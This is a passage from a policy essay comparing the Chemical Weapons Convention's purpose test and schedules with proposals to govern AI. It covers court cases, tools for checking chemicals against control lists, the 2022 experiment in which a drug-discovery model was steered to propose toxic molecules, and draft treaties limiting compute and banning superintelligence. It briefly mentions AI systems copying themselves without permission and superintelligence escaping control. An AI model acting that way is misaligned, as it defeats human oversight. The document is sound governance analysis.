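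On 2 June 2014 all nine Supreme Court justices agreed to overturn Bond's conviction, but for different reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, started from the rule that a federal statute displaces the states' traditional role in criminal law only if Congress clearly intended it to. The majority found no clear sign that Congress had meant to cover an assault like hers. According to SCOTUSblog, they did not consider her chemicals the kind of deadly toxin that people associate with chemical weapons.

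The majority also worried that the government's reading would cover the detergent under the kitchen sink, and even a parent who considered poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar. They suggested that Pennsylvania's own laws were enough to punish an assault, and that preventing chemical warfare did not require the federal government to "reach into the kitchen cupboard", as Arms Control Law's *Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court* (2014) reports.

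Justice Antonin Scalia thought the statute plainly covered Bond. In his view, Congress had defined "chemical weapon", so the Court had no reason to consider the term's ordinary meaning. He reasoned that Bond's chemicals could injure people and that she used them to injure somebody, which is not a peaceful purpose. Scalia called the majority's approach "result-driven antitextualism", according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana. He would have freed Bond by holding that Congress had no power to apply the law to her. Willamette Law Online's *Bond v. United States* (2014) lists Justice Clarence Thomas as joining his whole opinion and Justice Samuel Alito as joining the first part, on the statute's meaning.

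Scalia had the better reading of the definition. The detergent example leaves out the exception for permitted purposes, under which detergent kept for washing dishes is not a chemical weapon on either side's reading. The goldfish example is more troubling because the definition includes harm to animals. Read literally, section 229 would make many poisonings, even of a neighbour's dog, federal chemical weapons crimes.

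The majority avoided that result but left the limits of the law unclear. The statute's definitions don't specify which attacks are too ordinary to count. State assault laws also don't fully replace the statute, because they generally punish attacks and attempts, whereas the Convention also bans keeping a chemical for a future attack.

The ruling matters less outside the United States. The Court interpreted an American statute and did not decide what the Convention itself covers. Its main reason, protecting the powers of the states, also applies only in a federal country. Kiribati has no federal system, so judges there would need another reason to read the same definition narrowly.

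### Chemical weapons charges since *Bond*

Later defendants have had little success invoking *Bond*. In *United States v. Fries* (2015), the defendant had set off chlorine bombs that forced the evacuation of an entire neighbourhood. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction and called the case "entirely distinguishable" from the local crime in *Bond* (Justia, *United States v. Fries*, 2015). Chlorine is not on any schedule, so the conviction depended on the open-ended definition of a chemical weapon.

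The same year, another appeals court upheld convictions for using and possessing a chemical weapon and for tampering with a consumer product. FindLaw's *US v. Kimber* (2015) reports that the judges considered *Bond* and decided that section 229 still covered the defendant's conduct.

Courts have also rejected the argument that a crime was too local for federal law in ricin cases, which prosecutors brought under the separate American law on biological weapons. One defendant, Levenderis, kept ricin in a can at home and told the FBI he had thought about using it to kill his stepfather or threaten a cousin. An appeals court rejected his argument that this was too local, according to Justia's *United States v. Levenderis* (2015). In 2018 an appeals court affirmed the conviction of Le, who had ordered ricin on the dark net and argued that he had planned only a "local" murder, according to the Caselaw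 Access Project. The Le decision is weaker support for a broad reading of the law. Le had not raised the point at trial, so the court reviewed it only for plain error, according to Patterson Belknap's *Circuit Affirms Conviction Under Biological Weapons Act*.

The chlorine bombs endangered many people and ricin is a notorious poison, while Bond's chemicals caused one small burn. American courts therefore seem to apply a rough test of seriousness, which resembles the toxicity threshold that the Convention's negotiators dropped but has no numerical cutoff.

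Prosecutors had already used the open-ended definition for unlisted chemicals before *Bond*. In December 2010 a jury convicted Hessam Ghane of stockpiling and possessing potassium cyanide as a chemical weapon. An earlier trial had ended without a verdict, according to Judge Beam's appeal decision. Potassium cyanide is not in the statute's schedules, so prosecutors would have needed a different charge if the definition had covered only listed chemicals.

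The cases are too few to show exactly what the statute now covers. Marquette University Law School's *Bond v. United States* (2014) noted that prosecutors rarely used it. Appeal rulings also leave out the cases that prosecutors decided not to bring, so they cannot show whether the *Bond* decision has made prosecutors more cautious. They do show that American courts still apply the ban to unlisted chemicals, at least in attacks that a judge considers serious.

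### Officials and their lists

A court considers the purpose test after someone is suspected. But customs and licensing officers must decide on thousands of ordinary shipments, and critics fear that they will enforce the controls on scheduled chemicals and neglect unscheduled ones.

The OPCW's figures give some support to this concern. Its criteria for national laws call for controls on "scheduled and toxic chemicals", but its published figures on these controls cover only rules for reporting transfers of scheduled chemicals. A government could do well on this measure without supervising any unscheduled chemical.

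Before Hong Kong had a full ban on chemical weapons, it required traders to have licences to import or export scheduled chemicals. In 2001 its government told legislators that these controls did not meet all the Convention's requirements. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Chemical Weapons (Convention) Bill* proposed a general ban on chemical weapons and a permit system for facilities that handle scheduled chemicals. Factories making large amounts of unscheduled organic chemicals would have to notify the government. The plan required 18 new posts, at a cost of HK$12.2 million a year, to run the permits, enforce the law and provide laboratory support.

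The case for lists is that these officials could hardly work without them. A customs officer can check the name on a drum against a schedule, but cannot tell from the drum what the buyer intends. If every toxic chemical needed a permit, officials would have to process applications for bleach and weedkiller, leaving less time for dangerous cargoes. Lists are also fairer to traders, who need to know before a shipment leaves whether sending it without a permit is a crime.

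This is a good defence of using lists for permits, but it does not justify Botswana's definition, which puts the list into the criminal ban. Officials also need powers that do not depend on the schedules, for use in suspicious cases. Kiribati's Act lets an official demand information from anyone if it is relevant to enforcing the Act, and lets the police seize a suspected chemical weapon without a warrant. Hong Kong's bill would have let officers search any vessel or vehicle, and would have required anyone who found a suspected chemical weapon to report it.

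Such powers are of little use unless officials recognise suspicious orders or receive tips about them. That takes training and contact with suppliers, which a statute alone cannot provide. The OPCW has been preparing a collection of best practices for national chemical security laws and expected to make it available by 2026. It could also ask member states what they do about unscheduled toxic chemicals and publish the answers alongside its figures for scheduled ones.

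## Computer studies of the lists and of new toxic molecules

A customs officer can check the name on a drum against the schedules, but this can fail even when the shipper is honest. Chemists have been building software to fix this problem. Other researchers have tested how quickly computers can propose toxic molecules, including ones that nobody has thought to list.

### Why a name is not enough

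A chemical can have many names, and a shipper may use one while the list uses another. The Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023) gives 11 names for a single controlled chemical and notes that there are more. A chemical can also have variants, such as different salts, each with its own name and registry number.

Besides the schedules, the officer may have to check lists from the Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement, two groups of governments that coordinate their export controls. Some countries combine these into one national list, but others leave their officers to consult each separately.

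Family entries, which describe a common core and what may be attached to it, cause the most trouble. No printed list could name every member, since one of the entries added in 2019 covers about 300 billion molecules. A registry of known chemicals doesn't help with a molecule that nobody has reported. Somebody has to work out the molecule's structure, find the core, and check each attached part against the rules. According to the Stimson Center, a policy institute in Washington, this takes a trained chemist a long time and is extremely difficult for an officer without chemistry training. Officers typically have only seconds to decide, according to the center's *The Nonproliferation Compliance Cheminformatics Tool (NCCT) Moves to Field Testing*.

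The OPCW's online database of scheduled chemicals solves part of the problem. But it lists known members of the scheduled families one by one, so an officer who finds no match cannot be sure that the chemical is unscheduled.

### Teaching software to read the lists

In *Lists of Chemical Warfare Agents and Precursors from International Nonproliferation Frameworks* (2020), Costanzi, Slavick and colleagues laid the groundwork for a better tool by adding machine-readable molecular structures to the Convention's schedules and the lists of the Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement. They also found a discrepancy in an entry covering the defoliant Agent Orange and proposed a correction.

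The researchers then compared the entries using chemical "fingerprints", codes that record a molecule's structural features. Molecules with many features in common have similar codes, so a computer can sort the entries into related groups and show where the lists overlap. The researchers used this method to compare the 2019 additions to Schedule 1 with a recent change to the Australia Group's list, and suggested some further additions.

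This study of the lists showed how the entries relate to one another, but a similar structure does not guarantee similar toxicity. The study did not measure how often officials misread an entry.

The next step was a prototype for officials, the Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool. ("Cheminformatics" is the use of computers to organise and compare chemical information.) Costanzi's group at American University developed it with the Stimson Center, and it covers eight control lists. It works as follows:

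1. The user enters a name, a registry number or a structure.
2. The software converts the entry into a diagram of the molecule.
3. It puts the diagram into a standard form, so that different ways of drawing the same molecule give the same result.
4. It compares the result with a database of individual chemicals and families.

A Canadian response team tried the prototype on a laptop in 2022, during a simulated chemical incident. In tests that June, October and November, it could quickly identify a listed chemical "under the right circumstances". The second step was a weak point because the software often couldn't convert a name by itself, so users had to look the chemical up elsewhere first. It also couldn't process a batch of queries or pick out the relevant words on a customs form. The Stimson Center concluded that frontline officers could not use the prototype directly. This conclusion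 is credible because the developers were reporting a limitation of their own product.

The team also tested the prototype on real, randomly chosen, anonymised customs declarations, according to the Stimson Center's *Software Tools for Strategic Chemical Trade Control Enforcement* (2024). In March and April 2024, the team held workshops that included customs and trade-control officials from 13 countries. Participants wanted a cheap tool that would work offline. They also wanted it to check shipments as soon as the shipper submits the documents, because there is little time at the border.

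Costanzi has since written a new program from scratch, the Chemical Match Finder for Chemical Weapons Control Lists, which American University has released as a web application. It checks a chemical's structure against the schedules and the other two groups' lists. It is free, which meets the demand for a cheap tool, but it is little use at a border post with no internet connection. The university's announcement describes the design but gives no test results, so the evidence on how well this approach works still comes mainly from the earlier prototype.

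Even a program that matched chemicals to the schedules perfectly would solve only a narrow problem. It would flag triethanolamine shipped to a shampoo factory, because that chemical is on Schedule 3, but it would not flag chlorine intended for an attack, because chlorine is not on any schedule.

### The 2022 drug-discovery experiment

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for new medicines, was preparing a conference talk on how others could misuse such technology when its researchers decided to try it. They set the company's model to favour toxicity, and it generated about 40,000 molecules in under six hours, according to Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). Some of the structures were related to known chemical warfare agents. Fabio Urbina and three colleagues published the result in *Nature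 Machine Intelligence* in March 2022.

The result attracted a great deal of attention. The 40,000 molecules outnumber the entries in the OPCW's database of scheduled chemicals, which has fewer than 36,000. The researchers did not make any of the molecules or test any on living things, so they could not know how many were as poisonous as the model predicted.

A usable chemical weapon must be not only toxic but also possible to make, store and deliver. The model's score therefore has the same weakness as the toxicity thresholds that the Convention's negotiators dropped. The total also does not show how many of the molecules were missing from the schedules. Those that resembled known agents may well belong to a family that Schedule 1 already covers.

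Without relying on laboratory tests, the experiment showed that candidates can be found quickly and that a company with no interest in weapons had the means to find them.

### The OPCW's working group on AI

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has followed AI for more than a decade, but the agency expanded its work on the subject in 2024. That October, the OPCW and Morocco held a conference in Rabat on AI and the Convention, with 190 participants from 46 member states. The Director-General then assigned a temporary working group of 15 experts to study the subject during 2025. The group met twice in the Netherlands and once in Shanghai, at a Chinese centre for cooperation on AI. The Board's next session was due in May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board's Temporary Working Group* (2025).

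The group's final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out in March 2026 with 16 recommendations. It describes tools that can do much more than the 2022 model. "Agentic" AI systems can now coordinate several stages of design and testing, and work towards a broad goal for long periods with little human guidance. Other programs help chemists plan how to make a molecule. In "cloud laboratories", machines carry out experiments using instructions that customers send over the internet. A study by RAND, an American research organisation, identified 15 organisations that run such laboratories.

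The group worries about people combining these tools. Monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment might then reveal only part of a weapons programme, because the person giving the instructions need not buy or handle anything. The group bases this concern on published research and presentations by experts. It is an informed judgement about where the technology is heading, and the group did not measure how much the tools would help a would-be poisoner today.

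Much of the report is about how AI could help the OPCW. One proposal concerns a kind of list that gets less attention than the schedules, the reference libraries that laboratories use to identify unknown substances. A laboratory records the substance's spectrum, a pattern that depends on the molecule's structure, and looks for a match in a library. These libraries contain only a fraction of existing molecules, and the traditional method can't identify a substance that has no match.

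AI models could help investigators identify an unscheduled agent in two ways. They can predict the spectra of molecules that no laboratory has measured, which makes the library of spectra much larger, or they can suggest which structures might have produced a measured spectrum. The OPCW group wants the agency to evaluate such models and suggests workshops with the agency's approved laboratories to find the promising ones. This is sensible, since a wrong identification could lead to a false accusation against a government.

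The group also thinks AI could help keep the schedules up to date. A model could predict the properties of the poorly documented nerve agents added to Schedule 1 in 2019 and compare them with those of better-known chemicals. This would give a first indication of whether existing protective equipment is adequate. Similar predictions could identify other chemicals for members to consider in future amendments.

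The technology that can propose toxic molecules faster than members can list them could also help members write better lists. But it would not help them agree on changes any sooner, and publishing a list of threats found by AI would draw attention to those threats, as governments feared with Novichok agents.

The group also recommends that the OPCW build an AI system to convert members' declarations into searchable data, with experts checking the results, and consider using AI to look for inconsistencies. This recommendation is more routine but may do more for inspections. If software could pick out the obvious clerical errors among the mismatches in trade declarations, staff would have more time to examine those that might conceal a diversion.

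### Controls on the tools themselves

The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so the group's proposals rely on persuasion. The group recommends that the agency keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, warn them about the risks and encourage safeguards. These could include checking customers' identities and what they want the tool for, blocking attempts to design prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals, and testing models for dangerous abilities before release.

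These safeguards have the same two parts as the Convention. A filter needs a list or other description of dangerous molecules, and a check on customers concerns their purpose. The group also wants the OPCW to draw up signs of misuse that national authorities could look for. One sign it suggests is the acquisition of toxic chemicals, scheduled or not, "without legitimate context". This is close to the purpose test, and officials would need to know ordinary chemical research well to apply it.

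According to the OPCW group, a central concern at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, is that increasingly capable general-purpose models may make it easier to design chemical weapons. But *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a post on the blog osint4cbrne, argues that safety tests of the most advanced models examine biological risks in detail and mostly neglect chemical weapons. This is one blogger's assessment, but if it is right, the developers know less about chemical risks than their general statements might suggest.

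### Whether AI makes fixed lists obsolete

The general purpose criterion already covers new poisons, including those proposed by a computer. This follows from the treaty text and does not depend on the 2022 experiment. If the schedules defined the ban, fixed lists would be obsolete, because a computer can propose thousands of molecules faster than a committee can act on them.

The conclusion has more force for national laws like Botswana's, whose criminal ban depends on a list. AI makes that drafting error more dangerous.

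The working group warns that thousands of possible chemicals related to known warfare agents fall outside the current controls, and inspectors who look mainly for scheduled chemicals would have difficulty finding them. But people developed the Novichok agents, which were not on the schedules at the time, without AI.

The attackers in Syria used chlorine, sarin and sulphur mustard, which have been known for generations. This suggests that a lack of new poisons was not holding attackers back, although most of these attacks took place before the current AI tools existed. The old agents are also as deadly as ever. If members gave up the schedules because computers can invent new chemicals, they would lose their routine checks on chemicals that armies have already used.

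Another reply to the alarm about AI is that making and delivering an agent is harder than designing one, and the history supports this. According to the working group, would-be producers have needed ingredients, specialised equipment and practical experience that is hard to get from books. The 2022 researchers stopped before they faced any of these obstacles, so their result cannot show that the obstacles have gone.

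But these difficulties hold back amateurs more than governments, because a state with trained chemists and its own laboratories can already overcome most of them. The working group expects AI and automation to reduce the need for hands-on skill, although automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research. The best evidence would come from controlled trials that measure how much AI tools help untrained people with harmless tasks.

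The purpose test is hard to apply to computer-designed poisons. The most objective part of the test compares the quantity of a chemical with its stated purpose, and a molecule that exists only as a file has no quantity. The Convention bans developing chemical weapons, so a government that designed a poison in order to use it would arguably be in breach before making any. But its accusers would have to prove its intent, and a drug company that screens out toxic molecules may have a very similar file for a lawful reason.

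## Proposals and comparative studies that carry the model over to AI

The OPCW's working group studied AI as a tool for making poisons. Other researchers treat advanced AI itself as the danger and ask which arms control treaties governments could copy. Many start with nuclear weapons. The literature review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the Chemical Weapons Convention among several treaties that researchers have drawn on for possible agreements about military AI.

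Writers who apply the Convention to AI have mostly borrowed its institutions and inspections and have paid much less attention to the general purpose criterion.

### Five security agreements compared

In an early study, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compared the OPCW with four other arrangements:

- the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear programmes to weapons
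- the START treaties, which cut American and Russian long-range nuclear arsenals
- the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls
- the Biological Weapons Convention

They chose these five cases because all concern dual-use technologies, but they do not describe a systematic search for cases. For each, they looked at its purpose, the powers of the body that runs it, how members share control, and an example of non-compliance.

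Their account of the OPCW covers routine and challenge inspections, the Executive Council, and Syria's violations. It leaves out the schedules and the general purpose criterion, so it is more useful for running an AI treaty than for defining what the treaty would ban.

Wasil and his co-authors conclude that verification is essential. They suggest giving the countries that lead in AI extra weight in decisions, hiring technical staff who can keep up with the field, and rewarding members with access to safe uses of AI, much as the OPCW supports peaceful chemistry. They warn that an agency without powers of its own may have to rely on the UN Security Council, which deadlocked over Syria.

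Their case for verification relies heavily on the example of the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union belonged to that treaty while running Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 employees. It came to light only when scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system, partly because it thought violators could still hide their work.

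This is the closest the study comes to a controlled comparison, since both treaties ban weapons by purpose and only the chemical one has inspectors. But the treaties differ in the weapons they cover and the industries they affect, and they took effect 22 years apart. OPCW inspectors also failed to find the weapons that Assad's government had hidden. Wasil and colleagues credit the authority to conduct challenge inspections with a "crucial" role in the OPCW's effectiveness, although no member had requested one by mid-2025.

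*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests another possible explanation for the Convention's success. It argues that chemical and biological weapons are unreliable, hard to control and often less useful than conventional ones, so governments gave up little by banning them. The paper also compares AI with these weapons and with nuclear arms on eight dimensions, including strategic value and the time available to negotiate. The ratings are the author's judgement. If they are right, the weapons' poor military value may have contributed more to the Convention's success than inspections did.

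Five agreements that differ in so many ways cannot show which feature made one of them work, and it isn't obvious which ones count as successes. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a history of the subject, treats success as a matter of degree and notes that even the Convention, one of the most effective agreements, has had violators. Such comparisons are a good source of designs and of known ways to fail, but they are weak evidence that a design would work for AI.

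### Chips as precursors

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses the chemical model more directly. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments stop any training run above an agreed amount of compute. Most of the team are independent researchers, and one belongs to the campaign group PauseAI.

They prefer to limit compute because regulators can measure it before a dangerous model exists, whereas tests of a finished model can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. They call the Convention's control of precursors a "strong analogy" for controlling specialised chips, because a company needs large numbers of these chips to train an advanced model, just as a weapons maker needs precursors.

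The team examined four precedents that had dealt with similar problems, such as dual-use technology and coordination between countries. Besides the Convention, these were the nuclear non-proliferation system, the Wassenaar Arrangement, and Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. For each, they described how it sets rules, enforces them and checks compliance, and then named a limitation. They would adapt four features of the Convention:

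- **Declarations:** governments would declare their data centres, and chip makers would report their output to a global registry.
- **Precursor control:** regulators would track the most important chip-making tools, register shipments of chips, and limit how fast chips can exchange data.
- **On-site inspections:** auditors would visit large data centres and check the records that cloud companies keep on their customers.
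- **Challenge inspections:** governments could request an inspection of any facility they suspected of exceeding the limit.

The proposed register of chip-making equipment and materials has three tiers, a little like the schedules. They cover the main manufacturing and design tools, critical components and materials, and the equipment for packaging finished chips. The tiers follow the stages of production, while a chemical's place in the schedules depends on its danger weighed against its civilian uses.

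Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose building some of the enforcement into the hardware. A chip could stop working once it had performed its permitted number of operations, or if a regulator revoked its licence. The Convention has nothing comparable, because chemicals cannot be disabled in this way.

Their description of the Convention omits the purpose test. They write that chemical weapons themselves "are not dual-use", which is nearly true of sarin but wrong for chlorine. Syria's hidden weapons also cast doubt on their claim that the OPCW's system makes a covert weapons programme difficult to maintain without detection.

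They do admit that the OPCW struggles with powerful or uncooperative states, especially in war zones. They also concede that their own plan needs political will and technology that may not exist yet. Because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, experts would have to keep revising the limit. Tests of what new models can do would help them choose the new limit.

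In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) asks whether engineers could build the controls that such plans assume. Ansari reviews policy and engineering literature, merges overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms, and rates each on a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative. Ansari also considers how well each would suit national regulation, a deal between two countries, a multilateral treaty, or industry self-regulation.

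Ansari's 2026 taxonomy mentions the Convention only briefly, in a discussion of precedents. Ansari refers to the schedules, on-site inspections and challenge inspections, and cites Al Ramiah and her co-authors for the analogy with precursors, but does not test their argument. Ansari discusses several weaknesses of the nuclear comparison, for example that chips emit no radiation that border guards could detect, but none specific to the chemical comparison.

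Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are generally the least developed. For example, chips that reliably count their own operations would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Of the six verification methods in the taxonomy, Ansari rates only physical inspection as deployable now, which is also the method the OPCW relies on. The ratings are based on Ansari's own reading of public sources, without a formal survey of experts, and the study does not model which governments or companies would support each measure.

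### Draft treaties against superintelligence

The most detailed proposals for a ban come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in catastrophe. It wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until there is a known way to do it safely.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That November, MIRI's governance researchers published another version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) outlines it informally.

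Both drafts forbid members from developing superintelligence "by any means". They define it as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The ban is based on capability, so it applies whatever the developer intends.

The drafters would have liked to base the training limits on capability too, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. So they use training compute as a proxy:

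- Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations is banned.
- Training one with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations is allowed under supervision.
- Training one with fewer than 10²² operations needs no approval.
- Further training of a model that existed before the treaty is banned above 10²³ operations.

A separate rule covers hardware. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The annotations explain the choice of 16 with a calculation, which works as follows:

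1. At the low numerical precision often used in AI, and running at half of their maximum speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.
2. They would take about 630,000 seconds, or just over seven days, to perform 10²² operations.
3. They would take a hundred times as long, or about two years, to perform 10²⁴.

Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the supervised range in a week, but would need two years of continuous computing to reach the banned range.

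The drafts come closest to the purpose test in a clause stating that unauthorised training above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An excessive quantity of compute thus establishes the developer's aim, much as an excessive quantity of a chemical defeats the owner's claim to a permitted purpose under the Convention. The main difference is that the drafts give exact figures, which Article II does not.

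The drafters also worry, as the negotiators of the 1970s did, that a partial ban would push research towards whatever it left out. In the annotations, they warn that a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to look for other routes to superintelligence, which is one reason for the broad definition.

Despite these similarities, the annotations never cite Article II. They use the Convention as a precedent for the treaty's institutions and procedures, and the names of the treaty's three main bodies come directly from the OPCW. The table compares some of the rules.

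| Rule | Convention | Draft published with the book |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 41 elected members | 15 members, with 5 seats reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council |
| Decision on a challenge inspection | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote to stop it | Needs the approval of a majority of the Council |
| Access to the site | Within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country | Within 24 hours of the agency calling the inspection |
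| Reply to another member's concerns | 10 days | 5 days |
| Notice of withdrawal | 90 days | 12 months, during which the state must give up or disable its large chip clusters |

The annotations describe the draft's challenge inspections as modelled on the Convention's, but the draft reverses the voting rule. A government that suspected cheating would have to win a majority on the Council for an inspection, which might be difficult if it were accusing a powerful country. Inspectors would get in faster once the Council agreed, but they might be sent less often.

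The draft's enforcement provisions also go much further than the Convention's. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, members could sabotage or bomb the facilities of a state that was trying to build superintelligence, even if that state had never joined the treaty. Under the Convention, the OPCW can restrict or suspend a member's rights, recommend collective measures such as sanctions, or refer a serious case to the UN.

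In the November version, Scher and colleagues at MIRI replaced most of the OPCW-style structure. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, and each could veto the technical agency's decisions. The Council would approve challenge inspections by consensus. Under these general rules, either country could apparently block an inspection of its own data centres, whereas the Convention excludes both the accuser and the accused from that decision. The researchers expect each country to rely largely on its own intelligence services to check on the other.

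They also want to restrict research. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 9 × 10²⁴ operations today would need 10²⁴ in two years and would no longer exceed the limit. A treaty that limited compute but not algorithms would therefore soon stop working.

They acknowledge that under such an agreement the world would lose some of the benefits of more capable AI, inspectors might leak secrets, the United States would give up its lead, and governments could abuse the monitoring system. They also say that the political will for it does not exist, and suggest building up to it in stages. The book's annotations add that their writers are not experts in international law and that many of the numbers are guesses.

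In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher cites the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions as precedents because they ban the development and stockpiling of an entire class of weapons. He also draws on American–Soviet arms control and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Red lines, human control and limits on ability

Other proposals suggest limits without drafting a treaty. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal launched during the UN General Assembly, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. Its examples included uses, such as mass surveillance, and behaviours, such as a system copying itself without permission. Banning uses resembles the general purpose criterion, while banning behaviours is closer to limiting capability.

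A month later, the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Whether the prohibition covered a system would depend on the system's capability.

Two further proposals appeared on 30 November 2026. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses.

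On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limits, though Anthropic disputes its usefulness.

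It is unclear whether the British government or OpenAI had the Convention in mind. Both proposals are also much less specific than the draft treaties about what inspectors would examine.

| Proposal | What defines the limit | What outsiders would check |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Pause Button | Training compute | Chips, chip-making equipment, data centres and cloud customers |
| The two draft treaties | Capability, with training compute as the working limit | Chip clusters, chip factories, training runs and research |
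| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Uses and behaviours | Left to governments |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Capability | Left to governments |
| Manchester Compact | Human control | Independent checks, with no details yet |
| OpenAI's limits | Capability, perhaps measured by perplexity | Evidence of adequate safeguards |

None of these proposals uses purpose as its general rule. An essay from the Hoover Institution helps explain why the chemical model can seem a poor fit for AI. According to the essay, the Convention shows how strong institutions can reinforce a taboo, but chemical agents "could be clearly identified and banned", whereas AI is a collection of dual-use technologies. That description of chemical agents is fair for the schedules but not for the purpose test, which also covers dual-use chemicals such as chlorine.

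## Testing the fit between chemical and AI prohibitions

The Convention combines rules and standards, which legal theorists often treat as alternatives. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, fixes in advance what people may do. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves an official or a judge to decide afterwards whether somebody broke it. The American legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the work each involves in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule takes more effort to write because lawmakers have to work out its content beforehand, whereas everybody who obeys or applies a standard has to work out what it requires. Rules are therefore worth the effort when the same situation keeps coming up, and standards suit conduct that is rare or varied.

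By this reasoning, the negotiators were sensible to use schedules for declarations and a purpose test for attacks. Every year, the operators of thousands of chemical plants have to determine whether they must submit a declaration, and the schedules provide precise criteria. Chemical attacks are rare and differ from one another, so governments and courts judge each one under the purpose test.

Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, distinguishes rules about means from rules about ends in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017). Rules about means tell a company what to do or what equipment to use, while rules about ends set a result and let the company choose how to reach it. That flexibility helps when technology changes, but rules about ends work only if the regulator can measure the result. A ban on superintelligence is a rule about ends, unlike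 a cap on training compute, and there is no agreed way to measure how close a system is to superintelligence.

### Seven features compared

The table pairs each feature of the Convention with its closest counterpart for AI. The verdicts assume that governments want the agreement to work.

| Feature of the Convention | AI counterpart | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Open definition | A ban on any system with a stated dangerous ability, however its developer built it | Yes as law, but the ability is hard to test for in advance |
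| Permitted purposes | Exemptions for medicine, research, defence and so on | Yes for misuse; no for superintelligence, if the danger does not depend on purpose |
| Quantity check | Comparing a developer's compute with its stated purpose | Partly, because a general-purpose model can justify almost any amount |
| Tiered lists | Tiers of chips or of training runs | Partly, because chips are reusable and limits go out of date |
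| Catch-all for unlisted producers | Declaration and inspection of every large data centre | Yes, and better than the lists |
| Amendment | Revising the compute limits | Only if it is much faster |
| Challenge inspection | Short-notice access to a suspected data centre | On paper, though no government had requested the chemical version by mid-2025 |

### Purpose and misuse

The negotiators designed the purpose test for things that serve both good and bad ends, and many AI systems do. A program that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems or help a thief break into them. A treaty could forbid anyone to build, adapt or supply such a program for attacks on hospitals or power grids, while still allowing the bank to use it. Like the ban on chemical weapons, the treaty would apply to techniques that nobody has invented yet.

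The Convention treats toxic chemicals as weapons by default, and toxicity limits which chemicals this covers before their purpose is considered. An AI treaty would need a different starting point because most AI systems are harmless. Its drafters would first have to name an ability that plays the same role as toxicity, such as being able to shut down a power grid.

The drafters of an AI ban would also have to decide whose purpose counts, which Article II of the Convention leaves open. A cylinder of chlorine normally has one holder at a time, but an AI model can serve millions of people at once, and its developer, its host and each user may have different purposes. The simplest solution is to judge each person by their own conduct. A user who plans an attack would break the ban, and so would a developer who adapts a model for that attack, but a developer who sells a general assistant would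 not.

Governments would argue about the exceptions, as they do over tear gas. A state accused of mass surveillance would probably call it law enforcement. This is a reason to draft the exceptions narrowly, but it does not make the purpose test unsuitable for prohibiting misuse of AI.

### Superintelligence and intent

The test fits a ban on superintelligence much less well. The argument runs as follows:

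1. The purpose test exempts anyone who has a permitted purpose and whose materials fit it.
2. A company building superintelligence will say, probably sincerely, that it wants to cure diseases or advance science.
3. MIRI and others who want a ban hold that the system would be dangerous whatever its developer wanted, because nobody knows how to control it.
4. The exemption would therefore protect the projects that the ban's supporters most want to stop.

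The argument depends most on the third step. People who expect developers to keep control of such a system will think its purpose matters a great deal, and they have no reason to give up the exemption, but they also have less reason to want the ban.

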